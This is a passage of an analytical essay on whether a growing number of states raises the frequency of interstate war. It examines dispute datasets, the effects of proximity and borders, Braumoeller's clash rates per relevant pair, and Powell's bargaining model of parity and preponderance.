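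The timing of disputes within pairs is another reason to doubt that new pairs are like old ones. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured 2,369 intervals between the end of one conflict in a pair of states and the start of the next in the same pair, from 1816 to 2014. They include disputes short of war. Between about 250 days and 55 years, the intervals follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.3, meaning that short intervals are very common and long ones thin out slowly. With that exponent, half of the intervals in the range are shorter than about three years. Pairs that have recently fought tend to fight again soon, and a pair of countries that have only just met has no such history. (A pair like Armenia and Azerbaijan, which came into being in the middle of a war, does.)

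### Fishing boats, troops and missing records

Gleditsch and Pickering think that Harrison and Wolf's increase is mostly an artefact of the dispute data. They find recorded deaths in only 313, about a fifth, of the 1,553 disputes that involved a use of force. They cite an estimate that about 7 per cent of all disputes between 1945 and 2001 were encounters between coastguards and fishing vessels in which the boat's home state made no demand. Another estimate is that fishing disputes make up about 25 per cent of disputes between democracies. Some displays of force are even more minor. In one, Mozambique condemned Swaziland for a border violation, Swaziland promised better relations, and the coders could find no further details.

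The counting rules can also inflate the count of minor quarrels. The coders begin a new dispute when an incident concerns a different issue or place, or comes more than six months after the last one. Once a dispute becomes a war, they stop adding new events. As a result, the Spratly Islands, about five square kilometres of land in the South China Sea, account for twelve disputes, while each world war is a single entry.

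Harrison and Wolf concede that they should have written "conflict" or "dispute" instead of "war", but they concede less on the substance. The other side responded with action of its own in 844 of the 1,553 uses of force, more than half. Harrison and Wolf also searched the descriptions of the 164 uses of force between 1992 and 2001, and found "fish" or "boat" in 49, "border" in 74, and words such as "troop", "attack", "bomb" or "kill" in 109. Searching for single words is imprecise, since a coastguard can also attack a boat. Still, the fishing disputes look too few to account for a thirteenfold increase by themselves.

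Harrison and Wolf have the stronger argument about the world wars. They count pairs of states, so a world war adds many pairs to their totals even though it is a single entry in the data. The data also contain at least thirty related conflicts around the Second World War, beginning with the clash between Japan and China at the Marco Polo Bridge in 1937. Their graph rightly shows two large spikes in the years of the world wars.

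The quality of the sources is a more serious problem. Newspapers and governments now leave far more records of small incidents, such as the seizure of a trawler, than they did in the 1880s. Gleditsch and Pickering suspect that this accounts for much of the increase. Harrison and Wolf call the idea plausible but say that their data contradict it. If researchers had missed minor incidents in the nineteenth century, threats and displays of force should make up a small share of the disputes recorded for that period, but their share is larger than in most of the twentieth century.

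This reply is weaker than it looks because seizures of fishing boats count as uses of force. If the early records omit thousands of these seizures, they undercount uses of force and make displays of force look relatively common, which is the pattern Harrison and Wolf report. A better defence is that Harrison and Wolf still find an upward trend in uses of force and wars when they drop the years from 1870 to 1914. This makes the poor coverage of the nineteenth century less of a problem, though record-keeping also kept improving after 1914.

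A second set of records, from the International Crisis Behavior project, shows the opposite trend. The project lists crises in which the probability of military hostilities rose, and it includes only two fishing disputes, both from the "cod wars" between Britain and Iceland. Gleditsch and Pickering find that these crises became less frequent between 1918 and 2007, and that the decline from the peak may have started even before the Cold War. On this evidence, serious confrontations did not keep pace with the number of pairs. Minor incidents quite possibly did, since more states have more coastguards and more borders to patrol.

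If Harrison and Wolf are right about disputes, the steady number of wars is more striking. Gleditsch and Pickering note that a growing number of disputes and a falling number of wars would mean that disputes had become much less likely to escalate. More states may well bring more disputes, but the number of wars also depends on how often those disputes escalate.

### What happens when a trend in time is added

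Both sides also ran regressions, which estimate how the amount of conflict varies with the number of states when other things are held fixed. Harrison and Wolf relate the logarithm of the number of disputes to the logarithm of the number of countries, controlling for measures of trade and democracy. They estimate a scaling exponent of 1.602, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.2 to 2.0, so twice as many countries go with about three times as many disputes. The estimate is between 1, which would mean that disputes grow in proportion to countries, and about 2, which would mean that they grow in proportion to pairs.

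Harrison and Wolf's equation has no time trend. The number of countries rose for most of the period, so the coefficient on it may include the effect of anything else that rose, such as the number of newspapers. Harrison and Wolf don't treat the estimate as final. The equation fails a standard check of its form, so they suspect that trade, democracy and the number of countries affect one another.

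Gleditsch and Pickering do include time, and they count wars under way instead of disputes. With a straight-line trend, they estimate

wars under way = 7.195 − 0.003 · year − 0.001 · number of states

Neither the year nor the number of states is statistically significant, and the equation accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation in war. Adding the square of the year, which allows the trend to curve, raises this to 14.5 per cent and changes the coefficient on the number of states from −0.001 to +0.038. With a still more flexible trend, that coefficient becomes statistically significant.

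A hundred extra states are thus associated with 0.1 fewer wars under way at any time if the trend is straight, and 3.8 more if it is curved. The second figure is implausibly large, because the world has gained well over a hundred states but has very rarely had more than three interstate wars in progress at once. The curved trend has to fall steeply enough to cancel nearly all the wars that the new states supposedly added. Two large effects that cancel each other fit the data about as well as two small ones would, and the 190 or so yearly totals provide little evidence for choosing between them.

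### Conflicts between states since 2023

The low point that Gleditsch and Pickering describe is over. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the highest since its records begin in 1946. The eight include the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel, and the conflicts between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Syria. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths worldwide.

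*Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), the Peace Research Institute Oslo's yearly overview, puts the figure for 2024 at four. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) described the 2024 total as the highest since 1987. Rustad notes that several dormant border conflicts turned violent in 2025 and that the trend continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran.

These figures are not comparable with Clauset's 95 wars, because the Uppsala threshold is only 25 deaths in a year. The eight conflicts are also active but not necessarily new. Our World in Data's *Number of new conflicts* (2026), which uses the same Uppsala data, counts a conflict only in the year it first begins, so it excludes renewed fighting between old enemies.

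Growth in the number of pairs explains little of the recent rise. The number of states hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so the fourfold increase must come from a higher rate per pair. The increase was also uneven. Israel was a party to three of the eight conflicts in 2025, while the world's 190 or more states form about 18,000 other pairs that were not in armed conflict. A few governments in a few regions changed the world total by more than the arrival of dozens of states did in the 1990s.

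Gleditsch and Pickering's series shows a small peak in the number of wars around the 1960s, when decolonisation created dozens of countries, but it fell to its lowest level on record after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up into new states. If new states had a large and regular effect on the number of wars, these two episodes should look more alike.

### One history and many causes

The total number of wars in the world can test the counting argument only if we also assume something about how everything else changed. Suppose the number of wars equals the number of states raised to the power b, multiplied by a factor for all other causes. In Jackson and Nei's figures, the number of countries rises from about 44 to about 160 while the number of wars barely changes. The table shows how much that factor would have to change for each value of b to fit these figures.

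| Scaling exponent b | Required change in the effect of all other causes |
|---|---|
| 2 | An elevenfold fall |
| 1 | A threefold fall |
| 0 | Almost no change |

The elevenfold fall is the same as the fall in wars per pair, and the threefold fall is the same as the fall in wars per country, because dividing by the number of pairs amounts to assuming that b is 2, and dividing by the number of countries amounts to assuming that it is 1. Trade or nuclear weapons are then supposed to explain whatever change is left over. Someone who is sure of the counting argument will therefore see an enormous pacifying force at work since 1950 in the same wars where someone who doubts it will see hardly any.

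Several changes could be such a force. As the number of states rose after 1945, a few states acquired nuclear weapons, trade far exceeded its earlier peak, democracy spread, and conquest lost most of its legitimacy. Jackson and Nei favour trade as the explanation. In their model, trade gives countries a reason to keep their allies and makes attacking a partner more expensive, while nuclear weapons without trade do not produce the dense and stable alliances of recent decades. Jackson and Nei note that container shipping cut the cost of trade from the 1960s, about when the rate of war per pair dropped.

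However, trade may have raised the risk of conflict as well as lowered it. Research by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, cited by Harrison and Wolf, found that from 1950 to 2000 trade between two countries made conflict between them less likely, but trade with the rest of the world made it more likely, because a country with many other partners loses less by quarrelling with one of them. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the growth of trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the yearly probability of conflict on balance, from 3.7 to 4.5 per cent. These conflicts are mostly disputes rather than the wars Jackson and Nei are trying to explain, so both accounts could be right. But if researchers cannot agree on whether trade raised or lowered the risk, they cannot separate its effect from that of the number of states.

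Some of these causes also helped create the new states. Harrison and Wolf argue that democracy and open trade make small countries more viable, as Alesina and Spolaore's model implies. If trade both makes existing states less likely to fight and encourages regions to break away, the number of states and the rate of war per pair will move in opposite directions even if neither affects the other. Controlling for trade in a regression would remove this problem only if the measure used captured all of trade's influence.

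In *From Empire to Nation-State*, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min avoid the changing list of states by recording outbreaks of war from 1816 to 2001 in fixed territories, whichever government controlled them. The number of units therefore stays the same when an empire annexes a kingdom or a colony becomes a country. They find that wars are much more likely during the expansion of empires and the creation of nation-states, and that these changes are themselves a cause of war. Imperial expansion reduces the number of states and the creation of nation-states usually increases it, but both go with more war. On this account, the danger comes from the change in political order and should pass once the new borders have settled. The counting argument instead predicts a higher level of war for as long as the extra states exist.

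Collecting more years of data will resolve this question only slowly. Clauset's record covers 181 years, but the number of states grew mainly in a few bursts, after the First World War, during decolonisation and at the end of the Cold War, and each burst coincided with an upheaval in world politics. The record therefore provides closer to three observations than to 181 for estimating the effect of n.

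Studies of individual pairs have the same problem, despite their hundreds of thousands of observations, because the number of states in any given year is the same for every pair. A researcher who allows each year to have its own level of risk, a common way to control for changes in weapons, norms and trade, cannot estimate the effect of n. One who instead assumes a smooth trend, as Gleditsch and Pickering did, gets an answer that depends on the shape of the trend. Such studies can still compare different pairs in the same year, when n and world conditions are the same for all of them, to find out which ones fight.

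## Neighbours, distance and which pairs can fight

Researchers who compare pairs of states in the same years agree that neighbours are much more likely to fight than states far apart. The counting argument, however, gives every pair the same chance of war. If the danger depends on distance, the risk a new state adds depends less on how many states exist than on how many it can reach.

### Borders and wars

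Lewis Fry Richardson, who argued that wars break out at a constant average rate, also found that states with more borders took part in more wars. He worked on his list of wars from about 1940 until his death in 1953, according to the American Scientist article *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, which shares its title with the book that published his results. Starr and Most (1978) repeated the analysis for the two decades after the Second World War, using two lists of wars and several definitions of a border, and their first results generally agreed with Richardson's.

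Borders may not cause this pattern. Large states tend to have many borders, but they also have large armies and interests in many places. Wars also help determine where borders run. According to *Lewis Fry Richardson* (Nils Petter Gleditsch, 2020), Richardson noticed that no four countries meet at a single point, as four American states do at Four Corners, and attributed this to war's role in drawing boundaries.

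Comparing pairs of states instead of single states avoids some of these problems. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, studied all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 to see which characteristics went with the start of a war. The documentation for peacesciencer describes this design as arguably the template for analysing conflict between states. Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, ranks Bremer's seven characteristics by the strength of their link with war, first one at a time and then in two models that include all seven.

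| Characteristic of the pair | Taken alone | First combined model | Revised combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 1st, raises risk | 1st, raises risk | 1st, raises risk |
| Major-power status | 2nd, raises risk | 4th, raises risk | 6th, raises risk |
| Alliance | 3rd, raises risk | 6th, no clear effect | 2nd, lowers risk |
| Militarisation | 4th, raises risk | 7th, no clear effect | 7th, raises risk (only combined with alliance) |
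| Both democracies | 5th, lowers risk | 2nd, lowers risk | 4th, lowers risk |
| Economic development | 6th, raises risk | 3rd, lowers risk | 3rd, lowers risk |
| Large difference in power | 7th, lowers risk | 5th, lowers risk | 5th, lowers risk |

Proximity ranks first in every column, but alliances go from raising the risk to lowering it in the combined models. Bremer thought distance explained the change. Neighbours are more likely both to be allies and to fight, so alliances look dangerous until the analysis takes distance into account. Ray objects that the combined models contain too many variables to tell which one reversed the result.

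In a 1993 follow-up paper, Bremer added a variable for whether the world had a dominant power at the time, and democracy became a stronger predictor of war than proximity. In a simple comparison, pairs with at least one non-democracy were almost 50 times as likely to start a war as pairs of democracies.

For the counting argument, though, distance matters more than democracy. Most pairs between 1816 and 1965 included at least one non-democracy, so leaving out pairs of democracies would have removed few of the possible wars. Leaving out distant pairs removes the great majority of them. The evidence on proximity is also fairly consistent. Ray's table of later research has eleven studies that include contiguity, which is associated with more conflict in ten and has no significant effect in the other.

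Contiguity only distinguishes neighbours from everyone else. *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering 2012) measures the distance between states in ten ways, using maps that are updated whenever borders change. For 1946 to 2001 the data contain 553,274 dyad-years, and in 294 of them the two states were at war. In the model based on the shortest distance between two territories, each extra 1,000 kilometres lowers the odds of war by about 27 per cent. The estimated risk of being at war in a given year is about one in 470 for states that touch and one in 10,400 for states 10,000 kilometres apart.

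This decline is gentler than one might expect, probably in part because of coalition wars. Each country that sent troops to defend South Korea in 1950 forms a separate warring pair with North Korea, and many of those countries were on other continents. Hardly any of these distant pairs would have gone to war on their own.

The strength of the effect also depends on how distance is measured. Pickering compares close pairs, at the 5th percentile of distance, with remote ones at the 95th. Close pairs are 4.7 times as likely as remote ones to be in a dispute when measured by the shortest distance, 24 times by the distance between capitals, and 33 times by average distance. The first figure is low partly because it leaves out neighbours, which make up less than 5 per cent of all pairs. The "close" pairs in that comparison are still 507 kilometres apart. The distance between capitals can make neighbours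 seem remote. Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 kilometres apart, but the United States and Mexico fought a war in 1846 across a long shared border.

### How many borders a map can hold

The number of pairs that share a land border has an upper limit, which follows from geometry. Suppose that every state is one connected piece of land on a flat map. Put a dot in each state and join two dots with a line whenever their states share a stretch of border. If each line passes through the border it represents, no two lines need to cross. The lines divide the map into regions, and the area outside them counts as one more. For any connected drawing of this kind, Euler's formula holds:

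dots − lines + regions = 2

With three or more states, each region has at least three lines around it. Each line has a region on either side, so there are at most two-thirds as many regions as lines. If n is the number of states and E the number of lines, then

n − E + (2/3)E ≥ 2, and therefore E ≤ 3n − 6

Seas that divide the map into separate continents only lower the number of pairs that share a land border. Among 192 states, at most 570 pairs can share one, about 3 per cent of the 18,336 possible pairs. The average state has fewer than six land neighbours however many states there are, although China has fourteen and Iceland has none.

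Splitting a country in two usually adds three pairs of neighbours. The halves now border each other, which makes one new pair. Each end of the cut usually meets an existing neighbour, which now borders both halves instead of one country, and this makes two more. If one end of the cut reaches the sea, the split adds only two pairs. If both ends do, as when the country is an island, it adds only one.

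Major powers can fight well beyond their borders. If m of the n states are major powers and each can fight any other state, they can form m(n − m) pairs with the rest and m(m − 1)/2 pairs among themselves. Five major powers in a world of 192 states make 935 + 10 = 945 pairs. The table adds these pairs to the limit on land borders.

| States | All pairs | Land borders, at most | Pairs with one of five major powers | Sum, as a share of all pairs |
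|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 253 | 63 | 100 | 64% |
| 75 | 2,775 | 219 | 360 | 21% |
| 192 | 18,336 | 570 | 945 | 8% |

(The last column is generous, since a major power and its neighbour count twice.)

Going from 23 states to 192 multiplies the number of pairs by 72, but the number of pairs that can fight by only about nine. If every pair that can fight had the same constant risk of war, the frequency of war would scale with the number of states with an exponent of about 1 instead of 2.

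Counting only the pairs that can fight brings the counting argument much closer to the historical record, but it still predicts too many wars. Interstate wars broke out about once every two years throughout the period, so the rate per pair that can fight must have fallen about ninefold. Geography can therefore explain a factor of eight in the seventy-twofold fall in the rate per pair. Trade, nuclear weapons, democracy or something else would have to explain the other factor of nine.

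The result also depends on the number of major powers staying fixed. In a world of 192 states and five major powers, a new minor state adds five pairs with major powers and usually a few more with its neighbours. If an existing minor state became a major power, it would be assumed able to fight all 186 other minor states, not just its neighbours among them. If the number of major powers grew in proportion to the number of states, the number of pairs that can fight would again grow with the square of n.

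### Overseas territory, narrow seas and long-range weapons

The limit of 3n − 6 applies only if each state is in one piece. French Guiana is legally part of France, which makes France a neighbour of Brazil and Suriname. Pickering argues that distances would become meaningless if every overseas possession counted, and so measures mainly from each state's mainland, with separate figures for special cases such as Greenland and French Guiana.

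In an age of empires, it matters a good deal whether colonial borders count. Britain and France are separated by the Channel at home, but their colonies shared long borders in Africa. When those colonies became independent, the number of states rose and the two powers stopped being neighbours there, a change that a count of states does not show.

Distant states can also fight over overseas territory. Britain and Argentina, whose mainlands are on different continents, fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Correlates of War data include this war, although Pickering cites an estimate of 910 to 950 battle deaths, which would put it just below the usual threshold.

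States can also be neighbours across water. Bear Braumoeller, the political scientist who warned that many countries are irrelevant to one another, told Popular Science that his strictest rule allowed up to 150 miles of sea between neighbours. Other researchers allow up to 400 miles. These seemingly small extensions of the land-border rule can change the scaling exponent.

If 20 states are spread evenly over a region and each has four others within 400 miles, 40 pairs are within that range. If every state then splits in two, each of the 40 new states has about nine others within 400 miles, because it is in range of its own other half and both halves of the four old states. The number of pairs within range rises to about 180, more than four times as many, as expected from the simple counting argument. The number of pairs that can fight grows roughly with n² if fighting requires only a weapon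 with a fixed range, but in proportion to n if it requires a shared border.

Most armies grow weaker with distance from home rather than having a fixed range. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose that strength falls by the same amount with each kilometre, and that each half of a divided state starts with half the strength. Each half can then project force only half as far, over a quarter of the area. In the example, each of the 40 new states can reach about two others, instead of the nine within the original range, and the number of pairs within range stays close to 40. The new states would have to keep the original range for division to add many pairs that can fight.

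### The usual filter and what it misses

Most researchers decide which pairs can fight by asking whether they are politically relevant, meaning that the two states are contiguous or at least one is a major power. The online chapter *Is War Disappearing?* gives yearly counts for several such rules. It counts each pair twice, once in each direction, so the figures here are half the chapter's. In 1816 there were 253 pairs, of which 60 were contiguous and 124 politically relevant.

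In 1816, 100 of the relevant pairs included at least one of the five major powers, and the other 24 were pairs of neighbouring minor powers. In 1822 the list of states grew by one. The total number of pairs rose by 23, but the number of relevant pairs rose by only five, one for each major power, and the number of contiguous pairs did not change.

We can check the filter against wars that nobody considered when designing it. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, lists several wars since 1945 that the Correlates of War Project had missed, including those between China and Taiwan in the 1950s, France and Tunisia in 1961, Indonesia and Malaysia in the 1960s, and China and Vietnam in the 1980s. All of these pairs were neighbours or included a major power. But Reiter also adds New Zealand's part in the Korean War, and the filter would not count New Zealand and North Korea as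 a pair that could fight.

The war between Iran and Israel is a more serious omission. The standard rule excludes the pair because they share no border, are not close across any sea, and neither is on the usual lists of major powers. Yet they could reach each other with missiles, aircraft and armed groups in third countries, which the rule doesn't take into account. Braumoeller told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a fair number of conflicts are between states the rule treats as irrelevant to each other.

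These omissions matter partly because there are so many irrelevant pairs. In a world of 192 states, nearly 17,000 pairs fall outside the filter. If each had only a one-in-100,000 chance of going to war in a given year, they would still produce a war about every six years. Their number also grows with the square of n, unlike the number of relevant pairs. If an irrelevant pair carried a hundredth of the risk of a relevant one, the irrelevant pairs would add about a tenth to the expected number of wars today, but in a world of about 1,600 states they would produce as many wars as the relevant pairs. A scaling exponent near 1 may therefore hold for a few hundred states but not for a few thousand.

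Braumoeller and Austin Carson replaced the yes-or-no rule with a measure that gives each pair a relevance between 0 and 1. A statistical model estimates this value from the two states' power and the distance between them. Nearly every country is highly relevant to the United States, while Egypt is relevant mainly within its region and Chile is relevant to hardly any country. The values for 1816 add up to about 100 pairs, compared with 124 under the standard rule.

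Braumoeller says that this measure is considerably better at catching the conflicts that the standard filter misses. That is an advantage, but it comes from fitting the measure to data about which states fought. Bolivia and Botswana have never been at war, and we cannot tell from the record whether they were unable to fight or had nothing to fight about. A model fitted to such pairs will therefore treat some states that had no reason to fight as if they had been unable to.

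### Clashes per relevant pair

Braumoeller used these measures to find out whether states have become less willing to fight. In 2013 he counted uses of force, from border skirmishes and missile strikes up to wars. The Mershon Center, his university's institute for security studies, reports in *Is War Really Disappearing?* (2013) that the number was fairly level until the First World War and then rose steadily, in line with the growing number of countries. He then divided the yearly totals first by all possible pairs and then by politically relevant ones, as the Mershon Center's *An End to War?* describes. The rate per relevant pair showed essentially no change over 200 years.

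Braumoeller concluded that countries had become no less willing to fight but less able to, because empires had broken up into states that were "smaller, weaker and farther apart". This partly supports the counting argument, because it suggests that the assumption of a constant risk per pair is roughly right for uses of force, provided that only pairs able to fight are counted. Under the standard filter, the number of clashes should then grow about in proportion to the number of states.

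His book *Only the Dead* (2019) describes larger changes over time. In a passage quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he writes that, leaving aside the world wars, the median rate at which conflicts began quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell abruptly by more than half. That leaves the rate at less than twice its starting level, so the two analyses differ more about how the rate changed in between than about the net change.

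Part of the difference arises because Braumoeller counted only uses of force that the other side answered in kind. He adopted this rule after the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that war has declined, objected to an early draft on the grounds that some uses of force carry no risk of war, as when an American warship fires missiles at a country that cannot respond. If one-sided attacks made up a larger share of the early cases, leaving them out would lower the early rates and make the later rise look steeper.

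For the book, Braumoeller also used a different method, one that detects sudden steps. A single trend line through a long rise and a sudden fall can be nearly flat. His method compares the average rate before and after each possible date, then shuffles the years thousands of times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. It found one step in the early 1850s, as the Concert of Europe, the great powers' system of consultation after 1815, was falling apart, and another at the end of the Cold War. Some versions of the analysis also show a step down around the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

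These steps do not follow the number of states. In the early 1960s decolonisation was creating new countries faster than ever, but the step that appears in some versions is downward. The drop at the end of the Cold War coincided with the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The new states added to the number of pairs by which Braumoeller divides, but under the standard filter they added too few to explain most of the drop. Going from 165 states to 190 raises the upper limit on relevant pairs from 1,299 to 1,499, which by itself would lower the rate by 13 per cent. The rate fell by more than 50 per cent, so most of the fall must come from fewer clashes.

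*Is War Disappearing?* repeats the analysis with newer data up to 2014, counting confrontations at every level, including threats. The yearly rate per relevant pair was about 0.9 per cent from 1820 to 1849 and 1.4 per cent from 1850 to 1879. It then stayed near 1.5 per cent, apart from peaks in the world wars and a somewhat higher level during the Cold War. The quadrupling does not reappear, perhaps because the count again includes threats and unanswered attacks. But like both of Braumoeller's analyses, this one shows no long decline.

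None of this establishes that the risk of war was constant. Braumoeller puts more faith in the figures for disputes because wars are too few to show clear patterns. Gleditsch and Pickering pointed out that disputes may have become less likely to turn into wars, and the same may be true of clashes. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports Braumoeller's finding that the tendency of wars to escalate has not changed, but this refers to how large a war becomes once it has passed 1,000 battle deaths. The chance of a clash reaching that threshold could still have fallen.

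Braumoeller also avoided the choice of pairs by adding together wars between states, wars between states and outside opponents such as colonies, and wars in which no state took part. He told 80,000 Hours that the yearly number of these wars showed no step up or down over 200 years. This total depends less on who counts as a state, since a war against an unlisted kingdom can still be counted in another category. The absence of a step is also hard to reconcile with the idea that creating more states creates many more wars.

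### Why neighbours fight

Neighbours may fight more often because they can reach each other easily, because they have more dealings with each other, or because they have territory to dispute. These explanations overlap, but they have different implications for how a new state affects the risk of war.

The simplest explanation is that neighbours can reach each other easily. The political scientist Harvey Starr distinguishes the opportunity to fight from the willingness to do so, and proximity clearly provides the opportunity but not a motive. Even in Pickering's model, adjacent states have only about a one-in-470 chance of being at war in a given year, and many neighbours have gone generations without a war. Proximity may be close to a necessary condition for war for most small states, but it cannot explain why India and Pakistan fight and Spain and Portugal do not.

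More frequent contact gives neighbours more occasions to quarrel, but also more reasons to get along. Furlong and Gleditsch (2003) argue in *The Boundary Dataset* that proximity affects friendly as well as hostile relations. They propose measuring opportunities for contact by the length of the shared land border, since most data classify both a short mountain frontier and a long open plain as "contiguous".

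Richardson recognised that a common border makes war more likely but also increases trade, which may make war less likely. He also found border lengths awkward to use, because a shorter yardstick follows more of the bends and gives a longer measurement. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found that trade between two countries made conflict between them less likely, which also counts against contact as a general cause of war. The subject of states' dealings with each other seems to matter more than their frequency.

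Territory is an obvious possible reason why neighbours fight. *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992* (Vasquez and Henehan, 2001) sorts militarized disputes by what the challenger wanted to change: the ownership of land, another state's policy, or its government. Territorial disputes were more likely than the others to end in war. Policy disputes led to war less often than expected by chance. Disputes over governments led to war more often than expected by chance only in certain cases, such as two-party disputes between minor powers.

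Vasquez and Henehan start with states that are already in a dispute, so their result cannot simply be due to neighbours having more disputes. It could still reflect distance, because states that quarrel over land are mostly neighbours, and neighbours can turn a quarrel into a war more easily than distant states can. They control for the period and for whether the states were major powers, but neither control separates the effect of disputing land from the effect of being neighbours. A better test would compare territorial disputes with other disputes among neighbours only.

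Contact between neighbours may cause most minor disputes, such as those over fishing boats, while disagreements over territory cause most wars. If so, new states with busy but settled borders would add many disputes but few wars. This would fit the pattern since 1945, although nobody could confirm it from world totals alone.

If reach matters more, a new state poses a lasting risk to every neighbour, and better weapons extend that risk to states further away. If territory matters more, the risk depends on whether the state's borders are in dispute, and it should fade once they are settled. Two separations in 1993 each added one state and one border between former compatriots. Eritrea left Ethiopia with parts of their border unresolved, and in 1998 the two countries went to war over it, killing tens of thousands of people. Czechoslovakia split along a line that both sides accepted, and the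 Czech Republic and Slovakia have never fought.

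## Equal and unequal power between two states

Theorists of international relations have disagreed for decades about whether two states are less likely to fight each other when they are evenly matched (parity) or when one is much stronger (preponderance). The counting argument gives every pair the same risk of war, regardless of their relative power. But if relative power changes the risk, two worlds with the same number of states could have very different numbers of wars.

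### Why equality might deter war or invite it

According to balance-of-power theory, equal power between two states keeps the peace because neither can count on winning, so both have to be modest in their demands. Quincy Wright, an American scholar of war, thought that a world of only two states would be very unstable unless they were nearly equal or had a frontier that was hard to cross.

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued the opposite, because a much stronger state gets what it wants without fighting and a much weaker one would be foolish to attack. In power transition theory, which Organski developed with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980), the danger of war comes when a rising state that dislikes the existing international order catches up with the dominant state.

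*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) points out that each side of this debate emphasises one of two opposing effects. As a state grows weaker, it becomes more likely to accept any particular demand, which makes war less likely. But its opponent knows this and demands more, which makes war more likely. Organski treats the demand as fixed, while balance-of-power theorists concentrate on the growing demands and pay less attention to the weaker state's growing willingness to give in.

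Wars between unequal states are easy to find. The Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939, Japan attacked the United States in 1941, and the United States went to war with Iraq in 1991 and 2003. In each case the stronger side had at least three times the capabilities of the weaker one on the index most researchers use.

The systematic studies that Powell reviewed reached conflicting results. Siverson and Tennefoss found equal power safer, while Kim and Moul found it more dangerous. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found an even distribution safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Maoz found no significant relationship, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman. Some of these studies measured how power was spread among all the major powers rather than within pairs, but that alone does not explain the conflict.

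### A bargaining model with numbers

Powell argues that relative power matters only in comparison with what each state already has. In his model, states A and B take turns proposing how to divide some territory. Each can accept the other's proposal, make a counteroffer or attack. The winner of a war takes all the territory, and both sides bear a cost. Both know A's chance of winning, p, and the share of the territory that A already holds, q, but neither knows the other's cost of war. This cost can include lives and money, and it also represents a government's general reluctance to use force.

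Suppose the whole territory is worth 1. A holds half of it but would win a war with probability 0.7. Each state's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If A's cost is 0.05, A can expect 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 from a war, which is more than the 0.5 it has. If A's cost is 0.3, it can expect only 0.4, so it would rather leave things as they are. A therefore prefers war to the existing division only if its cost is below 0.2, and B knows that the chance of this is 20 per cent.

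B holds half the territory but would win a war with probability only 0.3, so it has no wish to attack. At most one of the two states can prefer war to the status quo. Because their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of the territory, if one expects to gain from fighting, the other must expect to lose.

If B knew A's cost, there would be no war. If A's cost were 0.05, for example, B would offer it 0.65 and keep 0.35, which is more than B could expect from a war (at most 0.3). But B doesn't know A's cost, so any offer below 0.7 risks war. A accepts an offer of x unless its cost is below 0.7 − x, in which case it attacks. A has no reason to reject the offer and haggle. If A prefers war to the status quo, haggling only postpones the war, and if it doesn't, rejecting the offer without attacking reveals to B that A would rather not fight.

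B's best offer depends on how costly war would be for B. If that cost is 0.8, B's main options are:

| B's offer to A | Risk of war | What B can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 20% | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.30 |

B does best by offering 0.6 and accepting a 10 per cent risk of war. If its cost were below 0.6, B would concede nothing and accept the full 20 per cent risk. If its cost were 1, B would offer 0.7 and avoid war. There is a 60 per cent chance that B's cost is below 0.6, and otherwise the risk averages 10 per cent, so the overall probability of war is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 per cent.

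Powell derives a general formula for these assumptions. If g is the gap between p and q, ignoring its sign, then

probability of war = g − g²

as long as g is no more than ½. For larger gaps the probability stays at ¼. In the example, the gap is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. The next table applies it to two different divisions of the territory.

| A's chance of winning | War if A holds 50% | War if A holds 80% |
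|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equal power) | 0% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 13% |

When the states share the territory equally, equal power is safest, as balance-of-power theory expects. When A holds 80 per cent of it, equal power is the most dangerous case in the table, and the states are safest if A's chance of winning is also 80 per cent. A researcher who ignored the division of territory could find support for either theory, depending on which pairs were in the sample. Powell suggests that this may partly explain why earlier results conflicted.

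The percentages are not estimates, and they apply to a single dispute rather than a year. The ceiling of ¼ comes from the assumption that costs run from 0 to 1. The result that war is least likely when power matches benefits holds for any distribution of costs, as long as neither state likes risk for its own sake. For example, if the cost of war is never below 0.1, a gap of less than 0.1 between power and benefits cannot lead to war.

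In the model, states can fight even when they agree exactly about their chances of winning, because of uncertainty about how much fighting the other side is willing to bear. This differs from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars start because states disagree about their relative strength.

A different bargaining procedure would change the result. In James Fearon's model, one state presents the other with a military *fait accompli*, which the other must accept or fight to reverse, and the distribution of power has no effect on the probability of war. A state with better odds of winning demands more, and the extra demand cancels the other side's extra willingness to give in. The same offset occurs in Powell's model once the gap passes ½ and the probability of war stops rising.

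If Powell is right, a new pair of states adds to the risk of war only when the division of benefits between them doesn't match the division of power. One new country with valuable land and a weak army might therefore add several wars, while a thousand new pairs whose borders match their relative strength would add none.

### When power shifts quickly

Powell's 1996 model keeps relative power fixed, so it cannot test what power transition theory claims about a rising challenger. But as Powell (2004) notes, he and Fearon had both shown that a rapid shift in power can cause war when states cannot commit to an agreement.

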